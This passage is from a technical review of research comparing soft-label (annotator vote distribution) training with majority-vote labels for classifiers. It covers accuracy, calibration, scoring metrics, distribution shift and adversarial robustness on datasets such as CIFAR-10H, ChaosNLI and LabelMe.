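These results carry over only partly to annotators' votes. Distillation often deliberately flattens the teacher's probabilities by dividing the logits by a "temperature", which by itself shrinks the gradients. A teacher network also provides much more information than five votes do, because it gives a fine-grained estimate for every class, including how much a particular cat resembles a horse.

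In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) collected an average of six human annotations per image for two sets of handwritten-style digits. They trained deliberately tiny networks on soft labels and on majority-vote labels made from the same annotations, so both labels for an image had the same most likely class. Across six runs per method, training converged more stably with the soft labels. This result may not hold for larger networks.

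### Soft labels against separate votes on CIFAR-10H

Soft labels and sampled votes give the same average gradient from the same weights, but only sampled votes produce full-size hard-label steps. Comparing the two therefore tests whether small steps hold a model back. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh presented this comparison at a workshop of the ICML machine learning conference in 2026. They trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, from scratch on 8,000 of the CIFAR-10H images and tested it on the other 2,000. Training lasted 200 passes through the data, and they repeated the main comparison with ten random seeds, each with its own split of the images.

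Their sampled-vote method draws one vote per image at the start of each epoch. For comparison, they trained models on majority votes, on smoothed labels, and with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. The main score was the cross-entropy against the annotators' votes. No model can score below about 0.154, the entropy of the votes themselves.

| Training method | Cross-entropy against the votes | Accuracy | ECE | Entropy correlation |
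|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | 0.510 | 86.9% | 0.019 | 0.39 |
| Sampled votes | 0.505 | 87.0% | 0.019 | 0.39 |
| Majority vote | 0.728 | 85.7% | 0.070 | 0.29 |
| Label smoothing | 0.626 | 85.9% | 0.060 | 0.21 |
| Mixup | 0.553 | 88.2% | 0.098 | 0.25 |

Entropy correlation measures whether a model is less certain about images that annotators disagreed about. Training on soft labels and training on sampled votes gave nearly identical results on every measure, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Sampling made the updates noisier for contested images, as the identity predicts, but the noise evidently averaged out over 200 epochs. The correlation between the annotators' disagreement and the variance of the gradient in the last layer averaged 0.94.

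Sampled votes gave full-size updates, but the model did no better. Majority voting also gave full-size updates, and accuracy was 1.2 points lower than with soft labels. Two runs usually differ by about that much, but the gap is an average over ten runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. These results count against the idea that small updates hold a model back. Mixup had the highest accuracy but the worst calibration, so the ranking again depends on which of the two is measured.

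Training speed gives some support to the dilution view. The model trained on sampled votes reached 95% of its best score about 36 epochs before the soft-label model did, and reached its best epoch about 47 epochs earlier. That difference might matter to a developer limited to 50 epochs. A smaller average push can't explain it, because both methods give the same average push from any given starting point. The noise from sampling may have helped, or the learning-rate schedule may have suited sampling better.

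Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also tested a method they call multipass, which shuffles each image's votes once and then cycles through them, one per epoch. Multipass too matched soft labels when all the votes were available, as did a version with the votes in a different order.

Training on soft labels and training on sampled votes produced different solutions with the same score. The soft-label solution was sharper, meaning that the loss rises more steeply when the weights move away from it. The usual measure of sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives), was 242 for soft labels and 105 for sampled votes. Many researchers associate flatter solutions with better performance on new data. Models trained on sampled votes also resembled one another more closely across seeds and were slightly better at detecting images from outside the dataset. On the CIFAR-100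 benchmark, the best-known detection scores rose by about 0.01 on a scale where 1 is perfect. These benefits are small, and Gheibi and Ghazizadeh say they have observed the link between the training method and flatness but have not derived it.

In a further control, they shuffled the annotator distributions across images before sampling labels from them, so a photograph of a cat might be labeled using the votes for a photograph of a truck. Accuracy fell to 12%, barely above guessing, and the cross-entropy was 2.297, close to the 2.303 of a model that gives all ten classes equal probability. The model trained on shuffled distributions also had the flattest solution of all, which is a good reason not to treat flatness as desirable in itself.

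Gheibi and Ghazizadeh conclude that each image needs its own distribution. However, the shuffling control is weak evidence about disagreement, because it replaces the most popular class along with the minority votes, and wrong hard labels would also have ruined the model. Shuffling distributions only among images with the same majority label would be more informative. The label-smoothing model comes closer to that test. It received the right class and the same amount of softness for every image, and it matched the votes less well than the soft-label model. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) found a similar gap on ChaosNLI, a language dataset with 100 annotators per item. Five strengths of label smoothing gave entropy correlations between 0.45 and 0.49, while soft labels reached 0.64.

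### When each item has only a few votes

To imitate smaller panels, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh drew 5, 10, 25 or 50 votes at random from each image's distribution and trained models only on those votes, with five seeds per setting, but scored the models against the full set of votes.

| Votes drawn per image | Soft labels | Sampled votes | Cycled votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.586 | 0.560 | 0.565 |
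| 10 | 0.579 | 0.549 | 0.537 |
| 25 | 0.539 | 0.517 | 0.512 |
| 50 | 0.563 | 0.529 | 0.524 |

These figures are cross-entropies, so lower is better, and the separate votes beat the soft labels in every row. Accuracy was similar across the methods. The result is a little surprising because a soft label made from five votes has the same expected loss as sampling from those five votes, so any advantage must come from the path the model's parameters take during training.

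One possible explanation is that a soft label from five votes gives the network the same inaccurate target every epoch, which it eventually memorises, while the noise in separate votes makes the target harder to memorise. The improvement was indeed larger on images where the drawn votes were further from the full distribution, but the correlation was weak (roughly 0.05 to 0.16). In another test using the full distributions, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh kept each sampled label for several epochs before drawing a new one. Cross-entropy rose from 0.503 with a new draw every epoch to 0.546 with one every 5 epochs and 0.605 with one every 10. With a new draw every 50 epochs, a quarter of the training run, it reached 0.669, which is nearly as bad as with a majority vote.

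The evidence that separate votes are better than soft labels is weak. In nine of twelve comparisons, counting those with the reordered version of the cycling method, all five seeds favoured separate votes. But five seeds cannot produce a p-value below 0.031, and none of the twelve results is significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All the methods also did worse with 50 votes than with 25, although more votes should give better data. This drop is probably due to chance, since the votes for each setting were drawn independently, and it is almost as large as the advantage of separate votes. The experiment used only one dataset and one network. Votes drawn at random from a pool of 51 may also behave differently from those of a real panel of five, whose members might share a background or a misreading of the instructions.

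In *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025) compared soft labels with all-annotations training on six text classification datasets, running each method three times. The two methods generally performed about equally well. Soft labels did better on a small Arabic dataset about misogyny, with three annotations per item. With the 8-billion-parameter language model LLaMA 3, all-annotations training did better on a hate speech dataset and on ChaosNLI.

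If separate votes helped mainly when annotations were scarce, they should have helped least on ChaosNLI, which has 100 annotations per item, and most on the Arabic dataset. Kurniawan and colleagues suggest instead that large models have the capacity to benefit from seeing one answer at a time, but they leave this hypothesis for others to test. All-annotations training also makes the ChaosNLI training set 100 times larger, but giving the soft-label model as many training steps did not close the gap. For a developer who already has the votes, sampling or cycling through them takes no more compute per epoch than using a soft label, so both are easy to try.

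### How large a network needs to be

Mandal, Lin and Srikant (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Soft-Label vs Hard-Label Training in Neural Networks*, found that on difficult problems a network needs fewer neurons when trained on soft labels than on hard ones. If soft labels weakened the learning signal, they might have required a bigger model.

They analyse a network with two layers that sorts items into two classes. The soft labels come from an idealised teacher, an infinitely wide network, and the student learns by gradient descent with a limit on how far its weights can move. Two quantities matter. One is the loss ε that the developer is willing to accept, averaged over the epochs. The other is a margin γ, which measures how cleanly the infinitely wide network can separate the classes, so a small γ means a hard problem. Leaving out constant factors, the number of neurons that guarantees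 the desired loss is

soft labels: 1 / (γ² ε)

hard labels: (1 / γ⁴) × ln(1/ε)

If γ and ε are both 0.01, the formulas give 1 million neurons for soft labels and about 460 million for hard ones. On an easier problem, with γ at 0.5 and ε still at 0.01, they give 400 neurons for soft labels and about 74 for hard ones. The formulas omit constants that could change any of these numbers, so only the trend is informative. The hard-label figure grows much faster as the classes become harder to separate. Mandal and colleagues found a matching pattern in experiments, where soft labels gave higher accuracy and the gap widened as the data became harder to classify.

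The formulas give numbers of neurons that are sufficient but not proven necessary. The hard-label figure comes from adapting an earlier proof, and a better proof might lower it. It is still plausible that soft labels require fewer neurons, because a network trained on hard labels has to keep widening the gap between its logits, while one trained on soft labels only has to bring that gap to a finite value.

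Extending the result from the idealised teacher to a panel of annotators is harder. The teacher's probabilities vary smoothly from item to item and come from a network of the same family as the student, so the student can imitate them closely. When five people vote on a blurry photograph, the result can depend on which five were chosen, and the theorem does not cover targets with that kind of error.

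## Accuracy and calibration compared with majority vote

Training on soft labels can change a model less at each step and still produce one that is just as good. To test this, researchers train the same network twice on the same items, once on majority votes and once on all the votes, and compare the results. In an early test in 2015, Jamison and Gurevych found that training on all the votes did no better than majority voting on several language datasets, according to a survey by Uma and colleagues. But the test used only hard evaluation, which checks predictions against a single label per item.

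### Comparisons with neural networks

*A Case for Soft Loss Functions* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the gains Peterson and colleagues reported on CIFAR-10H carried over to other tasks. It added two datasets with far fewer votes per item. In one, annotators labelled the part of speech of each word in a set of Twitter posts, usually with five votes per word. In the other, LabelMe, they chose which of eight scenes (such as street, forest or coast) a photograph shows, with at most three votes per photograph. The paper measured accuracy against gold labels, which are reference answers that usually come from experts rather than the crowd. Training on soft labels gave higher accuracy than training on majority votes, by 2.1 percentage points on the Twitter words, 4.5 on LabelMe and 1.0 on CIFAR-10H.

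The two larger gains, on the Twitter words and LabelMe, came from putting the vote counts through the softmax function rather than from using the annotator distribution. If three annotators vote for cat and two for dog in a ten-class task, the annotator distribution gives the other eight classes zero probability, while softmax gives cat 0.57, dog 0.21 and each of the other eight about 0.03. This helps when votes are scarce, because the right answer may get no votes. On these two datasets, nobody had chosen the gold label for about 11% of the items. When there are many votes, softmax almost erases the disagreement. It turns a vote of 31 to 20 into a probability above 0.9999 for the winner. Softmax did worse than plain vote shares on CIFAR-10H, so the researchers used plain shares there.

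With plain vote shares on all three datasets, the gains are 1.1, 3.1 and 1.0 points. Uma and colleagues also seem to have used test accuracy to choose the better kind of soft label, since the same accuracies reappear in their main results. This slightly favours soft labels, because there was only one version of majority voting.

The survey that followed in 2021 is still one of the broadest comparisons. Uma and colleagues applied up to 17 training methods to each of six datasets and averaged the results of each method over 10 or 30 runs. The table shows accuracy against gold labels, in per cent.

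| Task | Classes | Median votes per item | Majority vote | Plain vote shares | Best soft label | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (Twitter) | 12 | 5 | 78.1 | 79.0 | 80.0 | 89.1 |
| Has the text already mentioned this entity? | 2 | 10 | 90.7 | 90.7 | 92.8 | – |
| Does the sentence say that one medical term causes the other? | 2 | 15 | 75.2 | 75.8 | 75.8 | 84.9 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 2 | 10 | 60.7 | 60.2 | 60.9 | 61.4 |
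| Scene in a photograph (LabelMe) | 8 | 3 | 80.2 | 83.5 | 84.7 | 97.2 |
| Object in a photograph (CIFAR-10H) | 10 | 51 | 65.3 | 66.5 | 66.5 | 65.6 |

Training on plain vote shares never scored more than half a point below training on majority votes. By the survey's count, soft labels were better than hard labels made from the votes on three datasets and about equal on the other three, all of which had two classes. Uma and colleagues suggest that a two-class model may do better by "taking a stand". Another possibility is that a split between two classes shows only how sure people are, while a split among ten also shows which wrong answers are plausible. The tied datasets also had the most disagreement, and two of them had fewer than 1,000 items, so the survey's results don't show which of these differences explains the ties.

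The largest gain was on LabelMe, which had the fewest votes and some of the least accurate annotators (69% on average against the gold labels). If annotators' mistakes made soft labels harmful, LabelMe should have been among their worst results. However, majority voting is a weak baseline there because two or three votes often produce a tie or a wrong winner. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method produces better hard labels by estimating each annotator's error rates from the pattern of agreement and giving reliable annotators more weight. Training on those labels gave 83.6% accuracy on LabelMe, within 0.2 percentage points of training on plain vote shares.

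Reliability weighting also explains the second row of the table, where the best soft label came from a similar model of annotator reliability. Hard labels from that model did just as well (92.9%), so the gain over majority voting came from discounting careless annotators rather than from softness. On the Twitter words and CIFAR-10H, by contrast, vote shares also beat the Dawid and Skene labels, by about a point.

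### When the votes beat the experts

The survey concludes that soft labels can beat even gold labels when a dataset is large and has many votes from good annotators. In these experiments, they did so only on CIFAR-10H, where soft labels scored 1.0 point higher than gold labels and training on all annotations scored 2.9 points higher, at 68.5%.

The gap between soft labels and all-annotations training is suspicious, because the two should have almost the same objective when every image has about 50 votes. To save computing time, the researchers used each image once per distinct label and multiplied the loss by the number of votes for that label. This made the total loss about 50 times as large, which may have acted like a higher learning rate. The network also performed far below its potential, reaching about 66% after training on 7,000 images, whereas Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's smaller network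 passed 85% with either kind of label after training on 8,000. Both experiments showed an advantage of about one point over majority votes despite using such different networks, which makes that result more credible than the size of the lead over gold labels.

Training on gold labels gave much better results on three of the other datasets, by more than 12 points on LabelMe. Much of that lead comes from a difference in how experts and the crowd applied the categories. In one LabelMe photograph, the gold label is "inside city", but two of the three annotators chose "tall building". A model trained on the crowd's answers learns to use the categories as the crowd did, which counts as an error wherever the gold label differs.

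### Throwing out contested items

In the survey, Uma and colleagues also tested discarding items on which annotators disagree, as Meta and NVIDIA do with preference data. They removed the items with below-average agreement and trained on the majority votes for the rest. Accuracy fell on five of the six datasets, for example from 78.1% to 72.2% on the Twitter words and from 60.7% to 54.8% on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

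Bad labels cannot explain all of this. When the researchers filtered the Twitter words the same way but trained on gold labels, accuracy fell from 89.1% to 79.8%. The contested words were therefore useful for training when their labels were right, perhaps because a model must be trained on hard cases to learn them. Filtering also leaves fewer training items, which could account for some of the drop, and the survey has no control that removes the same number at random.

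LabelMe was the exception, where filtering raised accuracy from 80.2% to 86.1%, higher than with any kind of soft label. The network for this task used image features from earlier training on other photographs, and the researchers think it could lose examples without much harm. This result is the survey's strongest support for the dilution view, though it supports deleting contested items rather than giving them a majority label.

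### Votes as a second task

A developer who has gold labels can also use the votes. In *Beyond Black & White*, Fornaciari, Plank and colleagues (2021) gave one network two output layers, one to predict the hard label and one to predict the soft label, and trained it on the sum of their losses. The votes influence the layers that both outputs share, but the answer still comes from the hard-label output.

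They tried this on the Twitter words and on a stemming task, where the model decides whether a proposed stem belongs to a word. With gold labels as the main target, adding the second output raised stemming accuracy from 73.6% to as much as 77.1%. This comparison was uneven because only the two-output network was trained on the votes. The researchers repeated it with majority votes as the main target, so that both networks learned from the same annotations. The table shows the version that performed best in most conditions. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent followed by F1, a score that is harder to inflate by favouring the most common answer.

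| Test | Majority vote alone | With soft labels as a second task |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, cross-validation | 75.2 / 67.0 | 76.0 / 67.8 |
| Part of speech, separate test set | 77.8 / 60.6 | 79.2 / 61.9 |
| Stemming | 71.3 / 58.9 | 77.5 / 57.9 |

The votes evidently contain useful information that the majority label leaves out. The six-point accuracy gain on stemming is less convincing than it looks, because F1 fell in all three versions of the method. The model may simply have chosen the more common answer more often. Fornaciari and colleagues say their method always improves performance significantly, which is true of accuracy in this table but not of F1.

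The survey tested the same design with gold labels. The second task raised accuracy on the Twitter words by one point, to 90.1%. It made no significant difference on two other datasets, and it lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on LabelMe and 3.2 points on CIFAR-10H. The accuracy evidence for the survey's advice to combine gold and soft labels when the votes are few or unreliable therefore comes mostly from one dataset.

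The better reason to combine them is that a developer can have both kinds of performance at once. On LabelMe, the combined network kept an accuracy of 96.8%, and its cross-entropy against the votes was 1.64, the same as with soft labels alone. Training on gold labels alone gave 5.16. (The good match with the votes presumably comes from the second output.)

### Accuracy on items that divide people

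Singh and colleagues chose datasets with more disagreement than most of these. In ChaosNLI (100 votes per item), annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In POPQUORN (6.7 votes on average), they rated how polite a text is on a five-point scale. The third was the CIFAR-10H selection weighted towards contested images.

They used large pretrained networks to turn each text or image into a list of numbers, and trained only a small two-layer classifier on top. This removes most of the differences in what the networks learn about language or vision, but the results might not hold if the whole network were trained. They searched for the best training settings separately for each kind of label, then repeated training with those settings using ten random seeds.

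| Dataset | Accuracy, majority vote | Accuracy, soft labels | KL divergence, majority vote | KL divergence, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| POPQUORN | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| CIFAR-10H, harder images | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

The gain on ChaosNLI was statistically significant, but the other two differences in accuracy were not. For the CIFAR-10H images, the reported p-value of 0.553 implies a 95% interval from a loss of about 1.7 points to a gain of about 1.0 points in accuracy. The experiment therefore rules out a large loss of accuracy but not a small one.

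KL divergence from the votes fell significantly on all three datasets. Singh and colleagues report an average reduction of 32%, but the reductions in their results are 13% on ChaosNLI, 16% on POPQUORN and 32% on CIFAR-10H, which average about 20%. Their models also became better at identifying items people disagree about, as the correlation between the model's entropy and the annotators' rose from 0.13 to 0.28 on ChaosNLI and from 0.35 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10H.

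The researchers chose the training settings with the lowest validation loss, and this may have made the majority-vote models less accurate. Under hard labels, that loss rises steeply when a model is confident and wrong, so the settings with the lowest loss may not have produced the most accurate models. Choosing settings by validation accuracy would have been a fairer test of accuracy, though it might not have changed the result.

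### Correcting labels or softening them

Collecting more votes records disagreement, but it can also change the most popular answer. Researchers who compare new soft labels with a dataset's old hard labels, as much earlier work did, may therefore attribute gains to softness that come from correcting wrong labels. Pavlovic and colleagues designed their digit experiment to separate the two effects. The problem is probably small for CIFAR-10H, where the majority vote matches the original label on 99.2% of images, according to the survey.

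One of their two datasets was a sample from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The other contained ambiguous digits that one neural network had made by blending two real ones and another network had labeled. Annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits on every image, and the researchers turned these answers into probabilities, giving "unsure" half weight. The new annotations changed the most likely digit for about 3% of the MNIST images and about 33% of the synthetic ones.

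The researchers then trained each network on the old labels, the new majority labels and the new soft labels. On unanimous synthetic images, replacing the old labels with the new majority labels raised accuracy by 9 to 15 points, and using soft labels instead added another 4 to 7 points. On MNIST, where the old labels were already good, the new majority labels made little difference. The next table covers the images on which annotators disagreed, where the annotators' most likely digit counts as correct.

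| Digits and network | Accuracy, majority label | Accuracy, soft label | KL divergence, majority label | KL divergence, soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 61.5% | 62.4% | 1.54 | 1.03 |
| MNIST, two hidden layers | 60.0% | 64.9% | 1.48 | 0.99 |
| MNIST, LeNet | 73.7% | 76.6% | 1.66 | 0.67 |
| Synthetic, one hidden layer | 55.2% | 59.8% | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| Synthetic, two hidden layers | 56.0% | 62.3% | 0.92 | 0.54 |
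| Synthetic, LeNet | 60.7% | 65.1% | 0.91 | 0.48 |

Soft labels made all six models better at picking the majority's answer on the images that people disagreed on. On MNIST, the gain was statistically significant for the two more capable networks. These results are direct evidence against the argument that soft labels leave a model too close to the boundary between answers.

Soft labels also raised accuracy on unanimous images, by 1 to 2 points on MNIST, although they are identical to majority-vote labels there. The models must have learned something from the contested images that helped with the unanimous ones. Agreement with the annotators improved mainly on contested images. On unanimous images, LeNet's KL divergence was about the same with both kinds of label (0.18 on MNIST and 0.26 to 0.27 on the synthetic digits).

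Soft labels from a neural network were a poor substitute for human ones. On contested synthetic digits, LeNet had a KL divergence from the annotators of 1.61 when trained on the original machine-made labels, against 0.48 when trained on human soft labels. The machine-made labels came from a single method, so a better one might come closer to human judgment. Pavlovic and colleagues also warn that results from digits and deliberately small networks may not apply to natural images or language.

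### How the choice of score affects the result

Training with cross-entropy on soft labels minimises the KL divergence from those labels, so testing with KL divergence favours models trained this way. Singh and colleagues present this match between training and testing as an advantage, but it also biases the comparison towards soft labels. The match was even closer in the survey, where Uma and colleagues scored models for the Twitter words and LabelMe against votes that had gone through softmax, the same transformation they had used to make the training targets.

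Scoring better on this test is still an achievement, because the model has to predict disagreement on items whose votes it has never seen. Even models trained on soft labels sometimes fail to do this. On two of the survey's datasets, the correlation between their entropy and the annotators' was only about 0.05.

Part of the improvement from soft labels comes from lowering the model's confidence on every item. In Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's experiment, label smoothing closed nearly half of the gap in cross-entropy between majority votes and soft labels without using any votes. Comparing soft labels only with majority votes therefore overstates how much a model has learned about particular items. Entropy correlation is a useful check because lowering confidence equally on every item doesn't raise it.

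The choice among soft scores can even reverse the result. The survey also used Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares the prediction q and the votes p with their average, m:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

On CIFAR-10H, training on soft labels instead of majority votes cut cross-entropy from 2.63 to 1.11 but slightly raised Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), from 0.399 to 0.427. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a single confident mistake can add an extremely large penalty, whereas JSD cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69.

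For example, suppose annotators all agree on the class of every photograph in a two-class test, and two models each choose the right class for two thirds of them.

| Model | Probability of the right class when the model is right | Probability of the right class when it is wrong | Average cross-entropy | Average JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.999 | 0.001 | 2.30 | 0.23 |
| Cautious | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.25 |

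The cautious model scores much better on cross-entropy because it is less confident when it is wrong. It scores slightly worse on JSD, which limits the penalty for the confident model's mistakes and rewards its confidence when it is right. The network in the survey was wrong about a third of the time, so something similar may have happened there. If a confident error would be very harmful, cross-entropy is the more relevant metric.

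Hard evaluation also depends on whose answer counts as correct. One CIFAR-10H image has the gold label "deer", but 33 annotators called it a dog, 13 a deer and 4 a horse. A model that answers "dog" is wrong by the gold label but right by the majority vote. On Pavlovic and colleagues' synthetic digits, the choice of reference label changed which training labels gave higher accuracy. Scored against the original machine-made labels on contested images, LeNet was 88.0% accurate after training on those labels and 59.4% after training on human soft labels. Scored against the human majority, it was 56.3% and 65.1% accurate, respectively.

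Accuracy ignores honest uncertainty, although Singh and colleagues object that it penalises it. Calibration against the majority label can penalise it, as with the blurry photographs, where a model that matched the votes exactly would have an ECE of 0.4. Because real models make mistakes, a low ECE against the majority label can also mean that a model is suitably unsure about its own errors, which is a different skill from recognising human disagreement. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found a lower ECE with soft labels, but this alone does not show which skill improved. Pavlovic and colleagues consider ECE unsuitable for contested items because it uses only the probability of the top answer. They relied on KL divergence and checked it with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between predicted and target probabilities. Soft labels improved both on contested images.

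One compromise between hard and soft evaluation is a version of F1 that keeps the gold label but gives an item less weight when few annotators agreed with it. On the Twitter words, this reduced the lead of the best method that used gold labels over the best one that didn't from 11.1 points to 5.8, so about half of the lead came from words on which the crowd and the gold label disagreed. Uma and colleagues recommend reporting a soft score alongside accuracy for any dataset with substantial disagreement, and they suggest using cross-entropy until researchers agree on a better measure.

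Learning with Disagreements, a series of competitions that ran in 2021, 2023 and 2025, has made soft scores more common. Its organisers score entries against the annotators' votes, and in 2025 they also asked teams to predict individual annotators' answers. Teams choose their own models and training methods, so the rankings do not isolate the effect of soft labels.

Soft labels improve the match with annotators more consistently than they improve accuracy. Measured by cross-entropy or KL divergence, they did better than majority votes on all six of the survey's datasets, on all three of Singh and colleagues' datasets, and on the contested images in both sets of digits. The effect on accuracy ranges from a gain of several points to nothing, and some of the larger gains shrink when soft labels are compared with a hard label that accounts for annotators' reliability. But the loss of accuracy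 expected under the dilution view did not appear. The largest drop from majority votes to plain vote shares in any of these comparisons was about 0.4 points, on a dataset of 800 items.

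## Performance on shifted and adversarial inputs

Most of the comparisons so far tested models on items from the same source as their training data. A deployed classifier also receives inputs unlike its training data (distribution shift), and may receive adversarial inputs, which somebody has altered slightly to make it fail. The claim that soft labels help with both goes back to Peterson and colleagues, who collected CIFAR-10H partly to test it. They argued that the votes record which classes resemble each other, as when some people mistake a blurry cat for a dog, and that a network that learns these resemblances should handle unfamiliar pictures better.

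### From CIFAR-10H to zebras

Peterson and colleagues trained eight convolutional neural networks, the standard image classifiers at the time, ranging from the older VGG design to the state-of-the-art Shake-Shake. They trained each network once on the soft labels and once on the original CIFAR-10 labels, which nearly always match the majority vote. They repeated this ten times per network, leaving out a different tenth of the 10,000 images each time, and averaged the results.

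The test sets were increasingly unlike the training images. The first was the other 50,000 images in CIFAR-10. The second was CIFAR-10.1, two overlapping sets of 2,000 new photographs that other researchers had chosen to match CIFAR-10. The third was 210,000 shrunken photographs of the same ten classes from ImageNet, a much larger collection. For the last, ImageNet-Far, Peterson and colleagues picked borderline animals and objects for each class, counting gazelles as deer and zebras as horses.

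| Test images | Accuracy, hard labels | Accuracy, soft labels | Cross-entropy, hard labels | Cross-entropy, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of CIFAR-10 | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-Far | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Soft labels gave higher accuracy for every network on every test set. Peterson and colleagues stress that the gain grew with distance from the training images, from one percentage point on CIFAR-10 to two on ImageNet-Far. But the networks also made far more errors on ImageNet-Far, and soft labels removed a smaller share of them, about 4% compared with about 6% on CIFAR-10.

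The cross-entropy here is measured against the correct class, not the votes, and it fell much more, by 29% on CIFAR-10 and 38% on ImageNet-Far. On ImageNet-Far, the hard-label networks had a higher cross-entropy than the 2.30 of a model that gives all ten classes equal probability. They classified nearly half of the pictures correctly, so they were evidently very confident in many of their wrong answers. Some of this may come from training for too long, since Singh and colleagues found that hard-label models' validation loss starts to rise earlier in training than soft-label models' does. Stopping the hard-label networks sooner might have narrowed the gap.

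### Staying accurate and knowing when one is wrong

A classifier can be robust to shift by still choosing the right class, or by becoming less confident when it makes mistakes, even if it makes more of them. The second kind of robustness is useful if a person can check the doubtful cases. *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024) describes a system of this kind for subjective language tasks. It compares a model's probabilities with the distribution of crowd workers' labels to help decide whether the model should abstain.

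Cross-entropy is an imperfect test of the second ability, because a model can also lower it by becoming less confident on every input. Suppose a developer halves all the logits of an overconfident two-class model. Its cross-entropy may fall a lot, but the order of its predictions from most to least confident stays the same, so a person who checks the least confident tenth gets the same photographs as before.

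Peterson and colleagues found that, on held-out CIFAR-10H images, networks trained on soft labels were far less confident in their wrong predictions than networks trained on hard labels, but only slightly less confident in their correct ones. Lowering confidence on every image can produce the same pattern, so this result does not by itself show that soft labels made the networks better at distinguishing their errors from their correct predictions. For example, if the gap between two logits is 8 for a correct prediction and 3 for a wrong one, halving both gaps lowers confidence from 0.9997 to 0.98 in the correct prediction and from 0.95 to 0.82 in the wrong one. The held-out images also came from the same source as the training images, so the finding does not directly concern shift.

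### Adversarial attacks

For the attacks, Peterson and colleagues first trained the eight networks on the ordinary 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, then continued training on the CIFAR-10H images with either hard or soft labels. The simpler attack was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes how the loss L changes with each pixel and moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss:

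x′ = x + ε × sign(∂L/∂x)

Averaged over the eight networks, accuracy under this attack was about 21% with hard labels and 24.5% with soft labels. Cross-entropy was 5.65 with hard labels and 2.83 with soft labels. The change in accuracy varied by network. Wide ResNet rose from 24% to 35% and one version of ResNet from 17% to 29%, but Shake-Shake stayed at 39% and PyramidNet fell from 22% to 19%.

The other attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many such steps while keeping the total change within a fixed limit. It reduced accuracy to 0% for every hard-label network and 1% for every soft-label network. The loss of the soft-label networks rose more slowly and levelled off, and Peterson and colleagues conclude from this that attacking them successfully takes much more effort. Soft labels made the networks less confident in their wrong answers, but an attacker who only needs a wrong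 answer would still succeed almost every time.

### Is it only smoothing?

One objection is that any softer target would have the same effect. Hard labels push a network towards extreme confidence, which hurts performance on unfamiliar inputs, and label smoothing or a similar method reduces that confidence without extra annotation. The attack experiment does not test this possibility because it compared soft labels only with hard ones.

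Peterson and colleagues tested other soft targets separately, again starting from networks already trained on the ordinary images. One was mixup, which uses no votes. Another averaged the votes within each class, so every cat had the same soft label however clear or blurry the picture. They also tried sampled votes. They report the cross-entropy for each network, and the table shows the averages over all eight.

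| Targets in the second stage of training | Against the votes | Against the correct class, CIFAR-10 | Against the correct class, CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Mixup | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| One soft label per class | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Soft labels | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| Sampled votes | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.37 |

(The last column uses the version of CIFAR-10.1 with equal numbers of each class.)

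Peterson and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from imitating human uncertainty and not merely from spreading the probability across classes. This holds for matching the human votes, where image-by-image labels clearly did best. On the new photographs of CIFAR-10.1, though, one soft label per class did almost as well as a separate one for each image, and mixup achieved well over half of the improvement without any votes. Mixup also beat soft labels on two of the eight networks. Spreading the probability therefore explains much of the gain under this mild shift. It may not explain all of it, since class averages still contain information about which classes people confuse, and mixup alters the images as well as the labels. Peterson and colleagues did not report these comparisons for ImageNet-Far, where the shift was largest.

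The table also shows that, on ordinary images, soft labels gave a slightly worse cross-entropy against the correct class than hard labels did (0.16 against 0.14, where lower is better), although Peterson and colleagues report no loss of accuracy.

*Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* makes a similar comparison, using three networks and varying the labels on 900 of the training images. One control used "uniform labels", which presumably spread the probability without regard to any annotator. Calibration error was 0.277 with hard labels, 0.203 with uniform labels and 0.201 with CIFAR-10H votes, so the votes added almost nothing beyond what uniform labels achieved. The votes helped more with cross-entropy against held-out votes, where uniform labels achieved about 60% of the improvement. Under the FGSM attack, the loss was 15.5 with hard labels, 10.2 with uniform labels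 and 8.8 with votes, but the 95% confidence intervals all overlapped. In an appendix test, label smoothing beat human labels on calibration and robustness when both were scored against CIFAR-10H, but not when they were scored against probabilities that annotators had stated themselves.

Other controls are less direct. The benefit that Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found from label smoothing was on ordinary images, and their shuffled votes gave most images the wrong class as well as the wrong amount of softness. Peterson and colleagues made soft labels by averaging the predictions of their eight hard-label networks. These had a cross-entropy of 0.41 against the votes, worse than any single network trained on soft labels, but they did not train another network on them. Pavlovic and colleagues did train on machine-made labels in their study of handwritten-style digits. Those labels matched people poorly,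 and it remains unclear from their results how such labels perform under shift.

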